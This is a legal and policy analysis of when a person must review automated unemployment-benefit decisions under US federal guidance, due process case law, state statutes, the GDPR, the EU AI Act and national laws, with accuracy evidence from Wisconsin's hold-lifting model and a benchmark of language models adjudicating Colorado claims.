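The first example is a machinist who loses his job when a factory closes. The handbook treats a "genuine lack of work" as raising no issue about the separation, so the main remaining step is to calculate whether he earned enough. Read literally, the letter would still require a merit employee to approve the result. The department probably did not intend this, since state computers have done these calculations for decades. Establishing that the layoff is genuine is harder. If the employer replies that it laid him off because he was too slow, the handbook counts this as a separation for another reason, and an adjudicator may have to decide whether it disqualifies him. Software that automatically pays claims for undisputed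 layoffs therefore has to detect when an employer's reply disputes the reason for the separation.

Next, suppose a claimant reports on her weekly form that she didn't look for work, and confirms the answer after the system warns her that it could cost her the week's benefit. If state law allows no excuse, software can deny the week under the handbook but not under the letter. The number of cases is large. Oregon made 40,071 determinations on issues other than separation in one quarter. If a merit employee spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 3,300 hours, or six to seven people working full-time for the quarter. A state could afford that, but five minutes may not be enough to do more than confirm what the software proposed.

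If the claimant sends no report, neither document supports an automatic denial. The handbook accepts automation only where the claimant has answered questions, and a claimant who sends nothing has given no answer to confirm. The letter allows a state to stop benefits from the date of the missed report if state law permits. A contractor may note the failure and telephone the claimant to ask what happened, but a merit employee must make the denial. A call would have helped people like Mendyk, whose questionnaire went to an old address, if the agency had her current telephone number.

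Finally, a cook's employer says it fired him for repeated lateness, and he says it kept changing his shifts without notice. Under either document, a person must decide this claim because the facts support more than one conclusion. How much software may do first is an open question. It may collect the facts, since the letter approves of online forms that respond to a reported dismissal by asking about earlier incidents and warnings. Software that also weighs the two accounts and recommends a result may go too far, because the letter reserves analysis of the facts for merit staff. Yet the letter also quotes a federal definition under which giving officials advice or recommendations is not normally an inherently governmental activity. It is therefore unclear whether the letter permits Nevada's tool, which recommends appeal decisions.

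The federal government handles the same problem somewhat differently in food assistance. Its regulations require merit staff to interview applicants and certify them. A study commissioned by the Agriculture Department concluded that bots may organise a case for a worker but may not approve, deny or change benefits, because a merit employee must make the final decision. Ho and colleagues note that the phrase "final decision" does not appear in the regulation. Still, a state can apply this rule more easily than the Labor Department's, because it does not have to work out where analysis begins. The Agriculture Department admitted that workers must review every update a bot makes, so they have as many tasks as before, even if each is quicker.

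### What has changed since 2025

In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor still listed the 2021 letter as active, with no end date. The handbook's status is less clear. The department now labels the handbook's covering letter, *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-13*, as cancelled, without giving a date or reason. Cancelling the covering letter does not necessarily withdraw the handbook, but a state that relies on the handbook to justify automated denials has a weaker case than it had before the cancellation.

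The department's latest program letters do not resolve the conflict. Those from No. 09-26 to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UIPL 01-27* cover matters such as funding, disaster benefits, identity checks and audits, and none is about merit staffing or automation. States and researchers have long wanted clearer guidance. *Can AI Improve America's Unemployment Safety Net?*, the Century Foundation's summary of a 2025 panel that included current and former state officials, calls for new guidance on which tasks software can handle and which need human judgment.

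The rules on who may employ the staff have loosened. In 2024 the Office of Personnel Management told states to use only state and local government employees to run programs covered by the merit rules. Its *Certifying the Use of a Merit Personnel System* (2025) reversed this. States may now choose between government employees and contractors unless another statute or regulation requires a particular kind of staff, but they must still certify that they meet the merit standards. The notice does not mention software, and it does not withdraw the Labor Department's letter, although a state might argue that the letter can't limit its choice because it is neither a statute nor a regulation.

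Meanwhile, states have gone ahead with automation. According to Ho and colleagues, agencies in the pandemic had to choose between meeting federal standards for speed and quality and obeying unclear staffing rules. Many chose speed, as Wisconsin did when it used a model to release held payments. The Department of Labor has apparently never withdrawn a state's administrative funding, its strongest sanction, so a state takes little risk by adopting the more convenient reading of the rules.

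### What the Constitution adds

The Constitution forbids states from taking someone's property without due process of law, which usually means fair notice and a chance to be heard. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this rule to New York City residents after officials stopped their welfare payments without a hearing. The Court held that officials must hold a hearing before stopping payments, because someone who depends on welfare may have nothing to live on while she waits. Officials must notify her of their reasons, let her speak and question the witnesses against her, and provide a reasoned decision from someone impartial.

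In *Goldberg*, the Court rejected written submissions as a substitute for an oral hearing, partly because many recipients could not write well enough to make their case. A multiple-choice questionnaire can be worse, since even a claimant who writes well can't explain a circumstance the designers didn't anticipate. But *Goldberg* was about the hearing before payments stop, and the Court did not consider whether a person had to make the initial proposal to stop them.

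Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court declined to require a prior hearing for disability benefits. Officials had ended George Eldridge's payments after reviewing a questionnaire he had completed and reports from his doctors, and he could have a full hearing only afterwards. The Court decided that this was enough by weighing three factors, which judges still use:

- The private interest at stake, which here means how badly the loss of benefits would hurt the claimant.
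- The risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of benefits, and the likely value of extra safeguards.
- The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost mainly because disability benefits did not depend on financial need and the decision rested largely on medical reports, which officials could assess on paper. Unemployment claims fall between the two cases. Unemployment benefits don't depend on financial need either, but they often replace a household's main income. Officials can check a wage record on paper, but the cook's case depends on whether he or his employer is telling the truth. That kind of question led the Court to require a hearing in *Goldberg*.

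The statutory duty to pay in full "when due" can protect claimants where the Constitution might not. California used to suspend benefits automatically whenever an employer appealed against a decision to pay them. In *California Department of Human Resources Development v. Java* (1971), the Supreme Court held that this violated the federal statute, so it did not have to decide the constitutional question. It interpreted "when due" as the earliest time at which payment is administratively feasible after both sides have had an opportunity to be heard. The same reasoning could apply to software that freezes payments to someone the agency has already found eligible. A state could respond that it has not established eligibility if it has new grounds to doubt the claimant's identity. The statute also entitles anyone whose claim is denied to a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal, even if software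 made the decision.

None of this gives claimants a constitutional right to have a person make the first decision. Whether a person must review the decision before a claimant loses money depends on the second *Mathews* factor, which here means how often the software is wrong and how many of its errors a reviewer would correct.

### Must an agency know its error rate?

Ho and colleagues base their main legal argument on that factor. They argue that an agency can't weigh the risk of wrongly depriving people of benefits unless it has evaluated the system that creates the risk, so adopting AI without evaluation probably violates due process. They think *Mathews* implicitly requires evaluation, and that agencies have neglected it because no court has stated the requirement explicitly.

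Suppose software stops benefits in 1,000 cases a week and 5% of the stops are wrong. At ten minutes a case, reviewing them all takes about 167 hours. If the reviewers' catch rate (the share of the software's wrong outputs that they correct) is 60%, they protect 30 people, at about five and a half hours of work per person. If only 0.5% of the stops are wrong, they protect three people, at about 56 hours each. A court could reasonably require review at the higher error rate and decline to require it at the lower one. An agency that has measured neither its error rate nor its catch rate can't tell which situation it is in.

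Ho and colleagues also doubt that lawsuits by individual claimants can keep a check on a system that makes so many decisions. In Michigan, eight years of litigation produced no ruling on automated fraud findings, which supports their view. They also argue that adopting AI without evaluation probably conflicts with procurement law and is probably "arbitrary and capricious", the standard courts use to overturn agency actions that lack a reasoned basis. To show that evaluation is practical, they point to the Internal Revenue Service, which assessed its telephone help line as it added machine assistance.

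Their reading of *Mathews* is plausible, but it goes beyond what the Court decided. The justices assessed the risk of error mostly by reasoning about the kind of evidence involved, and they were wary of statistics. The reversal rates presented to them ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases were counted. The published error rates for Michigan's system varied for the same reason. So even if a court accepted that agencies must measure errors, it would still have to decide which errors to count and out of which cases.

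One objection is that agencies rarely measure how accurately their staff decide either, so if failing to measure is unlawful, much of the manual work in American benefit programs may be unlawful too. Staff may not decide more accurately than software. In food assistance, where the government does check, Ho and colleagues report that nearly half of the denials in 2023 were improper or lacked adequate notice. They want agencies to compare whether a person or a machine poses the greater risk. This requires a human baseline, meaning a measure of how accurately and quickly staff decide the same kind of case without the software.

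The objection weakens the case for singling out software, but there is still a practical reason to test software first. A faulty rule in a program produces the same mistake in every case it covers, possibly thousands of times before the first appeal is heard. Adjudicators make different mistakes from one another, and a colleague or supervisor may notice some of them.

Unemployment agencies are better placed than most to compare automated determinations with others, because they already audit samples of their determinations. The audit form in the U.S. Department of Labor's 2012 handbook has a four-character field that states may use as they like, for instance to identify the adjudicator. A state could use it to mark determinations that software made, then compare how often these and other determinations pass. The state would need a larger sample than the federal minimum, and the handbook allows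 this. The comparison would still miss some automated decisions, because the audit excludes overpayments based on earnings that the claimant did not contest. Claimants who never saw the notice can't contest it, so some wrongful debts could go unaudited.

### State laws

State legislatures could settle for their own agencies what federal guidance leaves unclear. Michigan has done so for one kind of unemployment decision by banning fraud findings based solely on computer-detected discrepancies. Laws in other states tend to cover government software in general, and they require less than people might expect from the publicity about them.

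New York came closest to a general rule. The LOADinG Act, which the governor signed in December 2024, barred state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public benefits, including unemployment benefits, without continuing, meaningful human review. Reviewers had to understand the system's limitations, be trained to use it, and have the authority to change its decisions. These requirements were close to a workable definition of human review, but the act set no minimum time per case and no accuracy standard for reviewers.

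In February 2025 an amending law replaced these provisions, including the definition, with narrower ones. Agencies must disclose the automated tools they use in employment decisions, such as hiring, and the state's technology office must keep an inventory of AI systems. The law also protects state employees from losing their positions to AI. None of these provisions gives claimants the right to have a person examine their case. New York also has an internal policy, issued by the technology office in January 2024, that requires staff to make the final decision on matters affecting the public. The policy covers the state's labor department, but the technology office can rewrite it without a vote in the legislature.

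A 2023 California law, Assembly Bill 302, requires the state's Department of Technology to compile a yearly inventory of the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use or plan to use. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces discretionary human decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Software that helps decide unemployment claims seems to meet this definition, but state agencies reported no high-risk systems in the first inventory, published in 2025.

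That result is hard to accept at face value, because a few years earlier the state's unemployment agency had stopped payment on 1.1 million claims based on a contractor's fraud scores. Agencies may have stopped using such tools, or they may have reasoned that a score only prompts staff to look at a claim and so does not assist the decision. The law lets the agency that runs the software judge whether it assists a decision. Claimants and their lawyers could use a complete inventory to learn which systems to ask about, but it would not require anyone to review a claim.

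## What human involvement do European and other laws require?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. American claimants lack this right. But Article 22 has wide exceptions, and a member state can use one of them to let software decide unemployment claims alone. The EU's newer AI Act regulates benefits software even when a person makes the decision, though its main duties for agencies do not begin until December 2027.

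### What Article 22 forbids and allows

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The Court held that Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. Refusing an unemployment benefit clearly has legal effects. Article 22 covers fixed rules as well as statistical models, so Michigan's overnight fraud findings would have met all three conditions.

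The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle that applies even if the person never invokes it. This would matter to claimants like those in Michigan who did not see or open their notices. An agency needs a valid exception before it starts using the software.

The three exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises it. Only the last is much use to a benefits agency, because a claim for a statutory benefit is not a contract, and someone who needs the money for rent is hardly free to refuse consent.

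A law that authorises automated decisions must contain "suitable measures" to protect the people affected. For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22 requires at least the rights to have a person intervene, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. It does not list these rights for decisions authorised by law, but the Court read the article together with recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, and held that such a law must provide at least the same three rights.

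Article 22 of the GDPR lets a claimant ask for a person to review a decision after the software has made it. It does not require anyone to examine the case before payments stop, a protection that *Goldberg v. Kelly* secured for American welfare recipients. A claimant whose letters go to an old address may not learn that she can ask for a review. Recital 71 also gives fraud monitoring as an example of automated decision-making that a law may authorise, whereas the U.S. Labor Department requires merit staff to determine fraud. European law is therefore stricter than American law about automated decisions in general, but possibly more permissive about automated fraud findings, which did the most damage in Michigan.

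The other conditions concern accuracy. According to the Court, the safeguards in an authorising law must include appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and measures to correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of error, though the Court set no maximum error rate. The agency must also be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's general principles, one of which is that personal data be accurate. Dividing a quarter's wages by thirteen would be hard to defend under that principle. The duty also resembles the one Ho and colleagues tried to derive from *Mathews*, since an agency that has never measured its errors will struggle to show it has minimised them.

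Using health data in an automated decision requires a further justification, either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects the person's rights. Unemployment claims often involve health, for example when a warehouse worker quits because of a back injury. A state could therefore have a legal basis for automating wage checks but not for automating the decision on that worker's claim.

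### When a recommendation counts as the decision

Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, it seems agencies could easily avoid it by having an employee sign whatever the software proposes. The SCHUFA judgment made this much riskier.

SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and sells them to banks and other companies. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. The company described its methods in broad terms, withheld the details as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

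The Court held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. If the score were only a preparatory step, the Court reasoned, companies could get around Article 22. The bank would count as the decision-maker, but only the credit agency could explain the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that the ruling depends heavily on the finding that banks drew "strongly" on the scores.

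Unlike in this arrangement, a benefits agency usually runs the software and issues the determination itself. It could argue that the gap that worried the Court doesn't arise, since one body holds all the information and is responsible for the result. That argument has some force, but the Court also based its reasoning on the effect on the person, and a refusal based on a recommendation affects an applicant in the same way whether one organisation or two produced it. European data protection authorities had already taken a similar view in guidelines issued in 2018, under which a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

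So Article 22 may still apply to an agency whose adjudicators routinely sign the software's recommendations. The override rate, the share of recommendations that adjudicators change, can help show whether they do this, but the overall figure can mislead. Suppose software makes 10,000 recommendations, 9,000 to pay and 1,000 to refuse, and adjudicators change 400 of them, or 4%. If 390 of those changes turn payments into refusals, the adjudicators have overturned only 10 of the 1,000 recommended refusals, and the agency is treating a recommended refusal much as the banks treated a low score.

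Even if the software is right about those 990 people, its outputs could still count as decisions, because the Court did not ask whether SCHUFA's scores were accurate before deciding that they did. The agency would need other evidence that its adjudicators had judged the cases for themselves, such as records of calls to employers or of facts they added to the file. Without such evidence, the agency should assume that it needs a law authorising automated decisions.

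Such a law must also cover the step that counts as the automated decision. The German court in SCHUFA doubted that Germany's credit-scoring statute was enough, because it regulated the use of a score and not its calculation. A benefits statute that allows software to issue determinations might authorise a fully automated refusal but not a score that adjudicators always follow, because in the second case a person formally issues the determination.

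### What the agency must explain

People subject to automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025 the Court explained what this means in a case about a mobile phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, the organisation must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her the extent to which different data would have changed the result. If the organisation believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much she may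 see.

In Michigan, Khadija Cole had to infer that the agency had averaged her wages. An explanation that met this standard would have told her that the agency had divided her quarterly pay by thirteen and that her actual weekly wages could change the result. She could then have sent her payslips. A notice that only quoted the fraud statute would not have helped her do that.

This right applies only if the decision is automated in the Article 22 sense. If an adjudicator considered the software's recommendation but genuinely decided the claim herself, the claimant can still ask what data the agency holds but may have no right under this rule to learn how the software worked. The AI Act partly fills that gap.

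### How the AI Act classifies benefits software

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, classifies AI systems by their intended use. It bans a few uses and labels others "high-risk". Suppliers may sell high-risk systems, and agencies may use them, only if they meet a list of requirements. Annex III, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services", or to grant, reduce or revoke them.

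The annex does not mention unemployment, but *Recital 58* in the preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, names social security benefits, and social services that protect people in cases such as illness, old age and "loss of employment". It adds that people who depend on such benefits are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authorities. Recitals guide interpretation but create no obligations of their own, and someone could argue that insurance funded by contributions is not "assistance". The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, makes that argument hard to sustain. Its examples of high-risk systems include one that analyses whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and in what amount, and then makes a recommendation to a case handler.

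The Commission's other examples show where it sets the boundary. Some concern healthcare or other benefits, but the same reasoning should apply to unemployment claims.

| What the system does | Commission's classification |
|---|---|
| Recommends granting or refusing a benefit | High-risk |
| Flags possible fraud for staff to investigate | High-risk |
| Assesses unemployment claims and ranks them for handling | High-risk |
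| Answers an adjudicator's legal questions about a particular claim | High-risk |
| Answers factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
| Summarises reports that the adjudicator must also review | Exempt |
| Summarises an interview at which the adjudicator was present | Exempt |
| Chooses which office handles the claim | Outside the category |

On this reading, the fraud scores that stopped 1.1 million Californian claims would be high-risk, and so would Wisconsin's model for held payments. The Commission includes fraud flags because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension even if a person later decides whether there was fraud.

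The exemptions for summaries are less convincing. The Commission assumes that the adjudicator will check the summary against the reports or her memory of the interview, but an adjudicator with a full caseload may not.

These examples do not bind courts, and the European Commission released its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for comment in May 2026. According to a summary published by Mondaq, the draft also states that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. The act differs here from Article 22, whose prohibition stops applying once a person genuinely makes the decision.

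However, the act covers only AI, which it defines by the ability to infer how to produce an output. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. MiDAS and Robodebt, the two best-documented failures, were mostly systems of this kind, so the act might not have covered them. The boundary is unclear because a 2026 amendment includes "expert and knowledge-based systems" in a list of AI technologies. An agency with an old rule-based system has an incentive to argue that it isn't AI, even though the harm to claimants would be the same. Article 22 would still apply to such a system.

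### What oversight must make possible

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the act's current wording on human oversight, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
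- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output, in any particular case
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

A system designed like Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework would probably violate Article 14, because the framework's software gave officials no way to leave a payment in place.

The EU AI Act requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks and autonomy, but it does not generally require a person to approve each output. Two people must verify the results of certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on them, but the act has no such rule for benefits. It would allow an agency to let software decide weekly claims alone, provided staff monitored the results and could step in. Whether that was lawful would also depend on Article 22 of the GDPR and national law.

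Article 14 also does not specify how many errors overseers should catch or how long they should have for each case, which makes compliance hard to test. The duty to make people aware of automation bias falls mainly on the supplier. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. An adjudicator who knows about the bias may still lack the time to check each case properly with forty files to close by the end of the day.

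The agency has duties of its own as the "deployer". Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't mention giving them enough time, although "support" could reasonably include that. If the agency controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's rights, it must suspend it and inform the supplier and the regulator. It must also tell claimants that it is using the system on them, and it may not use a system that isn't in the EU's register.

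Agencies must keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would often be too short for benefits decisions. In the Michigan case, the judge relied on the "batch" entries in the system's log in 2020, more than five years after some of the findings.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person the right to an explanation when an agency makes a decision "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output and she considers that the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Because the output need not be the sole basis, a claimant could use this right even when an adjudicator had thought carefully about her case. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide the same one, so its practical effect is likely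 to be limited, according to an article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. It would still add something for unemployment claims decided with an adjudicator's real involvement.

### When these duties begin

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including benefits. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The postponed provisions include Articles 14 and 26.

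If a system enters service before December 2027, the rules apply to it from that date only if its design later changes significantly. Even without such a change, suppliers and agencies must bring systems intended for public authorities into compliance by 2 August 2030. An agency could therefore install a recommendation tool in November 2027 and run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied. Because the grace period covers the type of system rather than each copy, another agency could install the same unchanged tool in 2028 and also have until August 2030.

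Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, has formally applied since 2 August 2026. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets out the amended timetable, which postpones only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But the article that makes a system high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a claimant who asked for an explanation now might be told that no benefits system is legally high-risk yet. She would do better to rely on the GDPR if she could show that the decision was automated.

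### Four national rules

Article 22 lets member states authorise automated decisions, so when a person must intervene depends heavily on national law. Germany and Estonia have both authorised such decisions for social benefits. Canada and the United Kingdom, which are outside the EU, have taken different approaches.

In Germany, section 31a of the Tenth Book of the Social Code allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts stated by the person that the automatic procedure would otherwise miss. Human involvement is therefore triggered by something unusual in the case. Section 31a is more permissive than Germany's general law on administrative procedure, which allows full automation only where another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for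 judgment.

The duty to consider stated facts addresses a fault in Michigan's multiple-choice questionnaire. Suppose a German claimant writes that he quit his job because his employer had stopped paying him. Workers who quit without an important reason normally lose benefit for twelve weeks, and unpaid wages could be such a reason. The system would have to consider his statement, which in practice means recognising that it matters and passing the case to an official. This duty might not help him if the form had no space for the statement or he did not realise it was relevant. He could then file a formal objection, and the authority would have to re-examine the decision.

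Estonian law allows the Unemployment Insurance Fund to make benefit decisions automatically, without direct intervention by its staff. This works largely because the state already holds the facts it needs. Employers report wages every month and enter the legal ground for ending a job in a national employment register. The software can therefore look up facts that an American adjudicator might spend weeks establishing. A person becomes involved when the records do not settle the claim, or when the claimant exercises her right to be heard or asks for an internal review.

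Monthly reports also remove most of the need for income spreading. But the register contains the employer's version of events. If a worker resigned under pressure and the employer recorded an ordinary resignation, the software would apply the law correctly to a disputed fact. Nobody would have reason to question the entry unless she objected. An American state that copied Estonia's decision software without its records would still have to ask employers for the information.

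Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more human involvement for decisions with more serious effects. It has applied since 2019 to tools that assist officials as well as tools that replace them. The directive sorts systems into four impact levels, from level I, for decisions whose effects are brief and reversible, to level IV, for those whose effects are irreversible and permanent. At levels I and II, software may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process, and a person must make the final decision.

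Departments find the level by completing a questionnaire. A raw impact score of up to 25% puts a system at level I, up to 50% at level II, up to 75% at level III, and anything higher at level IV. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions, such as consultation, data testing and audit trails, may deduct 15% from its raw score. The deduction would move a system that scores 55% from level III to level II, removing the requirement for a person to make the final decision. That is reasonable if the precautions reduce errors, but the questionnaire mostly records whether they exist.

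An unemployment claim is also hard to place on this scale. An appeal can reverse a wrongful denial and restore the money, but it can't undo an eviction in the meantime. A department that considered only the benefit would choose a lower level than one that also considered what the claimant might lose while waiting.

The United Kingdom kept the EU's Article 22 when it left the Union, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. An adjudicator's signature on a fraud score probably would not count as meaningful involvement if the adjudicator had not looked at the file.

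The answer matters less now because the general prohibition has gone. The strictest limits apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. For other significant decisions, an organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Human intervention therefore usually happens at the claimant's request, after the software has decided. British benefits law was already permissive, since the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it.

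The 2025 act also lets the government specify by regulation when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A minister could use this power to require that reviewers have enough time and can contact the claimant, or to declare a brief check sufficient.

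## How accurately does AI decide unemployment claims?

Under the *Mathews* test, the need for human review depends partly on how often a system is wrong, and European law requires agencies that automate decisions to minimise errors. The error rates below vary widely because they come from different tasks and count different things as errors. Wisconsin's model for held claims had projected error rates between 5.5% and 26.8%. In a test built from Colorado's training materials, four AI systems from late 2025 were right at least 84% of the time when they had all the facts. When a necessary fact was missing, they detected this only 15% of the time on average. A method that made the software work through a checklist before answering got 89% of both kinds of case right.

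### Wisconsin's model for held claims

When Wisconsin's unemployment agency cannot confirm that a claimant qualifies, it places a hold on the claimant's account for each open question. The hold stops the claim until staff review it, which took months during the pandemic. *Processing Certain Unemployment Insurance Claims* (Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau, 2020) examined 250 people's claims, which took an average of 13 weeks to resolve. The agency was responsible for 11 of those weeks, often because it had not acted on information it already had or had not requested information it needed.

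On 28 November 2020, 65,348 people were waiting for the agency to review 98,915 holds. The often-quoted backlog of 770,000 counts weekly claims, so one person can account for several. The agency hired Google and a subcontractor, SpringML, to build a model from 2,945,120 holds that staff had resolved since January 2019. For each open hold, the model predicted whether staff would lift it and gave a confidence score between 0 and 1. The agency considered lifting a hold only if the score was above 0.7 or, for one type of prediction, 0.8. All other holds stayed in the queue for staff. According to the agency, nobody lost benefits because of the model, which could not deny a claim.

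The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau (2021) found that the agency used the model to lift 169,257 holds between December 2020 and June 2021, about 6% of the 3.0 million holds it lifted by all methods in the year to June. Managers approved each batch after staff told them how many holds it contained and what share would probably be wrong. The agency could not show that anyone had looked at the individual cases.

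The projected error rate ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%. Between 11 and 18 December, the agency lifted 45,913 holds at a projected error rate of about 23%, so it expected more than 10,000 of those decisions to be wrong. It had not set an error rate above which managers would reject a batch. But if it had left that whole batch for staff, about 35,000 holds that it expected to lift correctly would have stayed in place longer.

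If the agency wrongly lifted a hold, it could pay someone who was not entitled to the money, and Wisconsin law would prevent it from reclaiming the payment because the error was its own. An entitled person kept waiting if the agency wrongly left a hold in place. The published rates count only the holds that the agency wrongly lifted, so they don't measure how many people kept waiting when the model could have helped them.

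The accuracy figures also depend on staff's earlier decisions, because the agency counted an error whenever the model's prediction differed from the result staff had reached. If staff had routinely lifted holds they should have kept, and the model learned to do the same, the test would count those cases as correct. One check used 27,600 holds that were open on 7 November 2020 and that staff resolved by 20 November. Staff may have cleared the easier holds first. If so, the model probably made more mistakes on the remaining holds, which were the ones the agency used it for.

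### Did the model stay accurate?

The auditors mainly criticized the agency for not checking the model's accuracy after it began using it. The agency replied that no relevant law had changed and that a small new sample would be less informative than the original test. It also said that sampling would delay payments, because staff would have to decide by hand some holds that the model could have lifted. It added that retraining the model on recent data would make it worse, because the model would learn from its own earlier output. The auditors pointed out that they had asked for monitoring, not retraining.

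The agency could have avoided the delay by lifting the holds first and then having staff re-examine a random sample of them. A sample of 400 would have been enough to estimate the error rate to within about four percentage points. Checking the sample would have taken staff time during a crisis, but far less than reviewing every hold.

The agency also said that it had accepted high error rates only while the backlog was exceptionally large. The projected error rate was between 9.5% and 13.4% in January and February 2021, stayed at or below 10% after that, and fell to between 2.2% and 4.1% from mid-September. The agency achieved this by lifting fewer holds and relying on the more accurate predictions. These later figures are still projections from the 2020 test. The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Unemployment Reserve Fund* (2023) states that the agency corrected the deficiency in the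 2021–22 financial year, but does not explain how. In *Testimony on Proposed Audit of Unemployment Insurance Fraud and Investigation Activities*, Pechacek (2023), the head of the agency, described the project as groundwork for the more sophisticated tools the agency now uses.

Staff make mistakes too, but the agency had no error rate for holds they cleared by hand. It offered appeals as a substitute. In 2019, judges reversed 4,693 of the 13,466 determinations that claimants appealed, or 35%. As in Michigan, appealed cases were not a representative sample, so nobody can tell whether a projected error rate of 10% was better or worse than the staff's.

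These rates are also not directly comparable with the federal quality score, which measures how well an adjudicator gathered the facts, applied the law and explained the result. A model that lifts a hold without contacting anyone could agree with staff and still fail that audit. The staff decisions it learned from might have failed too, since some dated from 2020, when the national pass rate dropped below 60%. A projected error rate of 5.5% therefore does not mean the model is 94.5% accurate.

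The agency asked the U.S. Department of Labor to confirm in writing that the model met federal requirements. The department declined and said it would instead issue guidance to all states.

### Deciding without a necessary fact

Wisconsin's model predicted what staff would do. A language model can read what the claimant and employer wrote and apply the law to it, but it may reach a conclusion before it has the facts it needs. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested how often this happens. Colorado's Department of Labor and Employment gave them access to its training materials for adjudicators, and they wrote 250 questions about quitting, misconduct, availability for work and other issues.

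Of the questions, 111 included all the facts needed for a decision. In the other 139, the researchers had withheld between one and four necessary facts, so the right answer was "inconclusive". One case was about a worker dismissed for using a controlled substance at work without a prescription, and the statute sets five requirements for such cases. The models reached the right result when they had facts covering all five. When the researchers withheld one of those facts, standard models still issued a decision.

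The four systems were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents the user uploads. All could draw on the same Colorado statutes, regulations and guidance. The researchers tested all four with a plain instruction and three of them with a more detailed one, which told them to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing. The table shows how often each system was right.

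| System | Complete cases, plain | Incomplete cases, plain | Complete cases, detailed | Incomplete cases, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

Under the plain instruction, the systems scored between 42% and 54% overall, less than the 56% a program would have scored by answering "inconclusive" to every question. The mistakes could also have cost claimants their benefits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

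The 15% average partly reflects the wording of the instruction. The plain version told the systems to "provide clear determination" and did not mention that they could decline. When the instruction included that option, the average for the three retested systems rose from 18% to 66%. The low figure is still relevant to an adjudicator who types a question into an ordinary AI tool, but it does not show that the systems could not notice a gap.

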